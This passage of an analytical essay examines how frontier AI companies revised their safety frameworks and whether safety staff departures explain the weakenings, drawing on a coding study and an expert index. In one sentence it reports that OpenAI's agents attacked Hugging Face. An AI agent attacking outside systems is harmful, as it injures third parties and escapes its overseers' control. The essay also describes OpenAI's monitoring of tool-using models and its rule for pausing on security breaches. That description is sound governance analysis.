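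| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

When companies published their own account of a revision, they failed to identify 64% of the material changes, missing 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu counted a change as missed even if the company mentioned it vaguely, for instance by naming a group of commitments without saying whether they had been weakened or strengthened.

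Most of that gap comes from vague mentions. Companies described 37% of weakenings vaguely but only 22% of strengthenings, while they omitted similar shares of each (33% and 30%). The omissions fit the idea that companies lose track of their promises. But someone who describes a change vaguely probably knows about it, so the vagueness looks more like a preference for good news.

The study has some serious limits. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did the first pass of coding. Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items, they found slightly fewer weakenings (77% and 78% of changes, against Zhu's 85%). That suggests the direction of the result is sound, but all the coders followed the same rules. Under one of those rules, a change that made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another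 counted as a weakening. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the overall share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. There is no sign that Claude's coding favored Anthropic, since the share falls to 67% without Anthropic's revisions.

### Why more weakened clauses may not mean a weaker framework

Zhu counted every material change equally. Microsoft's switch to reviewing its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six counted as one weakening, and Meta's decision to drop a rule against releasing high-risk models also counted as one.

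Judgments of whole frameworks can therefore differ from the counts. By Zhu's count, OpenAI weakened 30 commitments in April 2025 and strengthened two. Yet a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it gave prominence to the risk from misaligned models used inside the company. The post also called the framework totally inadequate, especially on misalignment, and criticised its proposed safeguards.

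Stelling and colleagues help explain why outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. If a company replaces a slow test with a quick one, the new test may be just as good. Outsiders could judge this more easily if the company had stated how much risk it would accept, because they could check whether that limit had changed. But all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining such a limit, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Several also measured their risk against that of competitors, so the whole industry's standards could fall without any company breaking its own rule.

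In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's at C. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. These grades are an imperfect measure of changes in commitments because they also cover matters such as current harms, and because the institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents.

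The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause, which is more useful evidence here. This matches Zhu's counts for every company except Meta, which strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. Both findings can be right, since one promise not to release a dangerous model may matter more than dozens of promises about procedure.

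### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind presented its September 2025 revision as a strengthening, and news coverage described it the same way. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its danger thresholds, but Zhu found that one definition had become vaguer. The old version covered models that substantially speed up AI progress and gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. The new version dropped that figure. The company also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding on a release. But it extended the framework to new dangers, so it is debatable whether the revision weakened the framework.

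Seven months later the company clearly tightened the framework. It introduced thresholds for significant harm, which trigger precautions before a model reaches those for severe harm. It also raised its security standard for models open to misuse, with background checks for staff who have sensitive access and dedicated teams to watch for insider threats. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, called this a meaningful improvement but criticised the company for not explaining who can block a release.

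No public count exists of Google DeepMind's safety staff in either period. The well-known people who left the company in 2026, such as John Jumper and Jeff Dean, were not safety staff and left after both revisions. If staffing explained both revisions, the company's safety staff would have had to lose influence in 2025 and regain it within months, which is possible but which nobody has reported.

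Meta made at least one change without a new version number. Its February framework covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones, but by late March 2025 Meta had replaced the file with one that covered only models that exceeded them. Meta's earlier rule was also not to release any model that tests placed in its "high" risk category. Its April 2026 revision allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and this time the list of changes stated the new rule plainly.

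It is unknown whether notable safety staff left Meta in those fourteen months, and a lack of public complaints would be weak evidence that none did. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so former employees may have kept quiet for legal reasons.

xAI published no account of any of its revisions. In August 2025 it replaced a promise that outsiders would test its safeguards. In June 2026 it dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a test called MASK, and substituted general language about acceptable risk. The index reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team at all. That finding is less certain than it sounds, because xAI did not answer the institute's survey, as Axios noted.

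If the reviewers are right, xAI had few safety advocates to lose, so departures can hardly explain its weaker commitments. Its record still fits the broader idea that commitments tend to be weak without people to defend them. But executives who care little about safety would probably hire few safety staff and also make loose commitments, so the lack of staff may not be the cause.

### Stronger commitments after departures at OpenAI

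OpenAI has twice strengthened its commitments soon after losing safety staff. Jan Leike explained his resignation on 17 May 2024, and eleven days later the board created the Safety and Security Committee to advise it. OpenAI gave the committee 90 days to produce recommendations and named Sam Altman as one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's role might attract scrutiny after Leike's criticisms. But OpenAI had also closed its Superalignment team of about 25 researchers that month. The committee became more valuable later, when OpenAI made it independent of management.

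The changes in August 2026 went further. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's head of safety had left, and OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also required stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet. It extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical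 security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Still, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In July the Future of Life Institute had written that no company calling for a pause would commit to moving first.

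OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It had never given Superalignment the 20% it promised in 2023. The two percentages are of different totals, but OpenAI seems to have devoted substantial computing power to safety in response to a visible danger, after two senior advocates had failed to get it to do so.

Staffing does not explain the timing of these changes. OpenAI said they were part of a wider tightening as models improved, not just a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Part of the slowdown also followed from an existing commitment in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which required a halt at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Most of the company's best-known safety staff had left or changed posts by the time that framework came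 out, but it kept the requirement.

It is less clear whether OpenAI fully kept that commitment, because it let some work on Astra continue under stricter security. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI also promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September it was still drafting rules for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is weaker than a promise to produce them.

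In September OpenAI also brought back Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation described a narrower role, in which he joined its own board and its Safety and Security Committee but became only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Since the committee oversees safety practices across the company, he still has more formal power than most of the safety staff who left.

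OpenAI's losses did not stop there. Within a month of Christiano's appointment, the company had dismissed three safety researchers and David Robinson had resigned.

### What five companies can establish

The table below sorts periods at the five companies by changes to their safety commitments and departures of safety staff. A period counts as a net weakening if the company weakened more existing commitments than it strengthened. A departure is notable if the person was a senior or publicly known member of the safety staff. OpenAI's 2026 entry is based on its announced practices, because its promised new framework was still unfinished.

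| | Notable safety departures | No notable safety departures | Staffing unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Net weakening** | OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025; Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026. Sources: Zhu for the texts, Fortune and CNN for the departures | No confirmed case | Anthropic, September 2023 to October 2024; Google DeepMind, February to September 2025; xAI, February to August 2025 and December 2025 to June 2026. Source: Zhu |
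| **No net weakening** | OpenAI, July to October 2026. Sources: OpenAI for the practices, Bot Mutiny for the departures | No confirmed case | Google DeepMind, September 2025 to April 2026; Meta, February 2025 to April 2026; xAI, August to December 2025. Source: Zhu |

The middle column is empty, partly because companies do not publish lists of their safety staff, so nobody can yet run the test properly. Even with such lists, a company where nobody leaves would be rare. At Anthropic's ordinary turnover of about 11% a year, a team of 30 has only about a 3% chance of losing no one in a year. A better test would name a few senior people at the start of each period and check whether they were still there at the end. At the same turnover, a group of five has about a 56% chance of staying intact for a year.

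The first major revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, is the closest to a case where commitments weakened while safety staff stayed. Anthropic retains staff better than its main rivals, and it had just hired Leike and John Schulman from OpenAI. Yet the revision weakened 47 commitments and strengthened ten. One of the 47 was the original promise to pause whenever the company's safety measures fell behind its models. Under the new text, the company could instead act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If none of Anthropic's senior safety staff left in the preceding year, this revision would show that commitments can weaken without departures.

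Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite supports the same conclusion, although the table lists it among the periods with departures. The table shows which events happened in the same period, but not their order. Mrinank Sharma left shortly before the rewrite took effect, but Holden Karnofsky, who was himself on the safety staff, had been pushing for the change for a year. This evidence suggests that commitments can probably weaken without departures. OpenAI's August 2026 changes also show that commitments do not always weaken after departures.

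Five companies are too few to support much firmer conclusions. Suppose complete staffing records showed that three companies had lost notable safety staff and weakened their commitments, while the other two had done neither. Even this perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten. Counting several periods at each company gives more cases, but they are not independent, because the same executives made many of the decisions.

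Departures could still contribute to weaker commitments even if commitments sometimes weaken without them. Suppose six of ten companies that kept their safety staff weakened their commitments, as did nine of ten similar companies that lost theirs. Departures would not be necessary for commitments to weaken, but they would probably account for about three of the nine cases where staff left. Even with twenty companies, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time.
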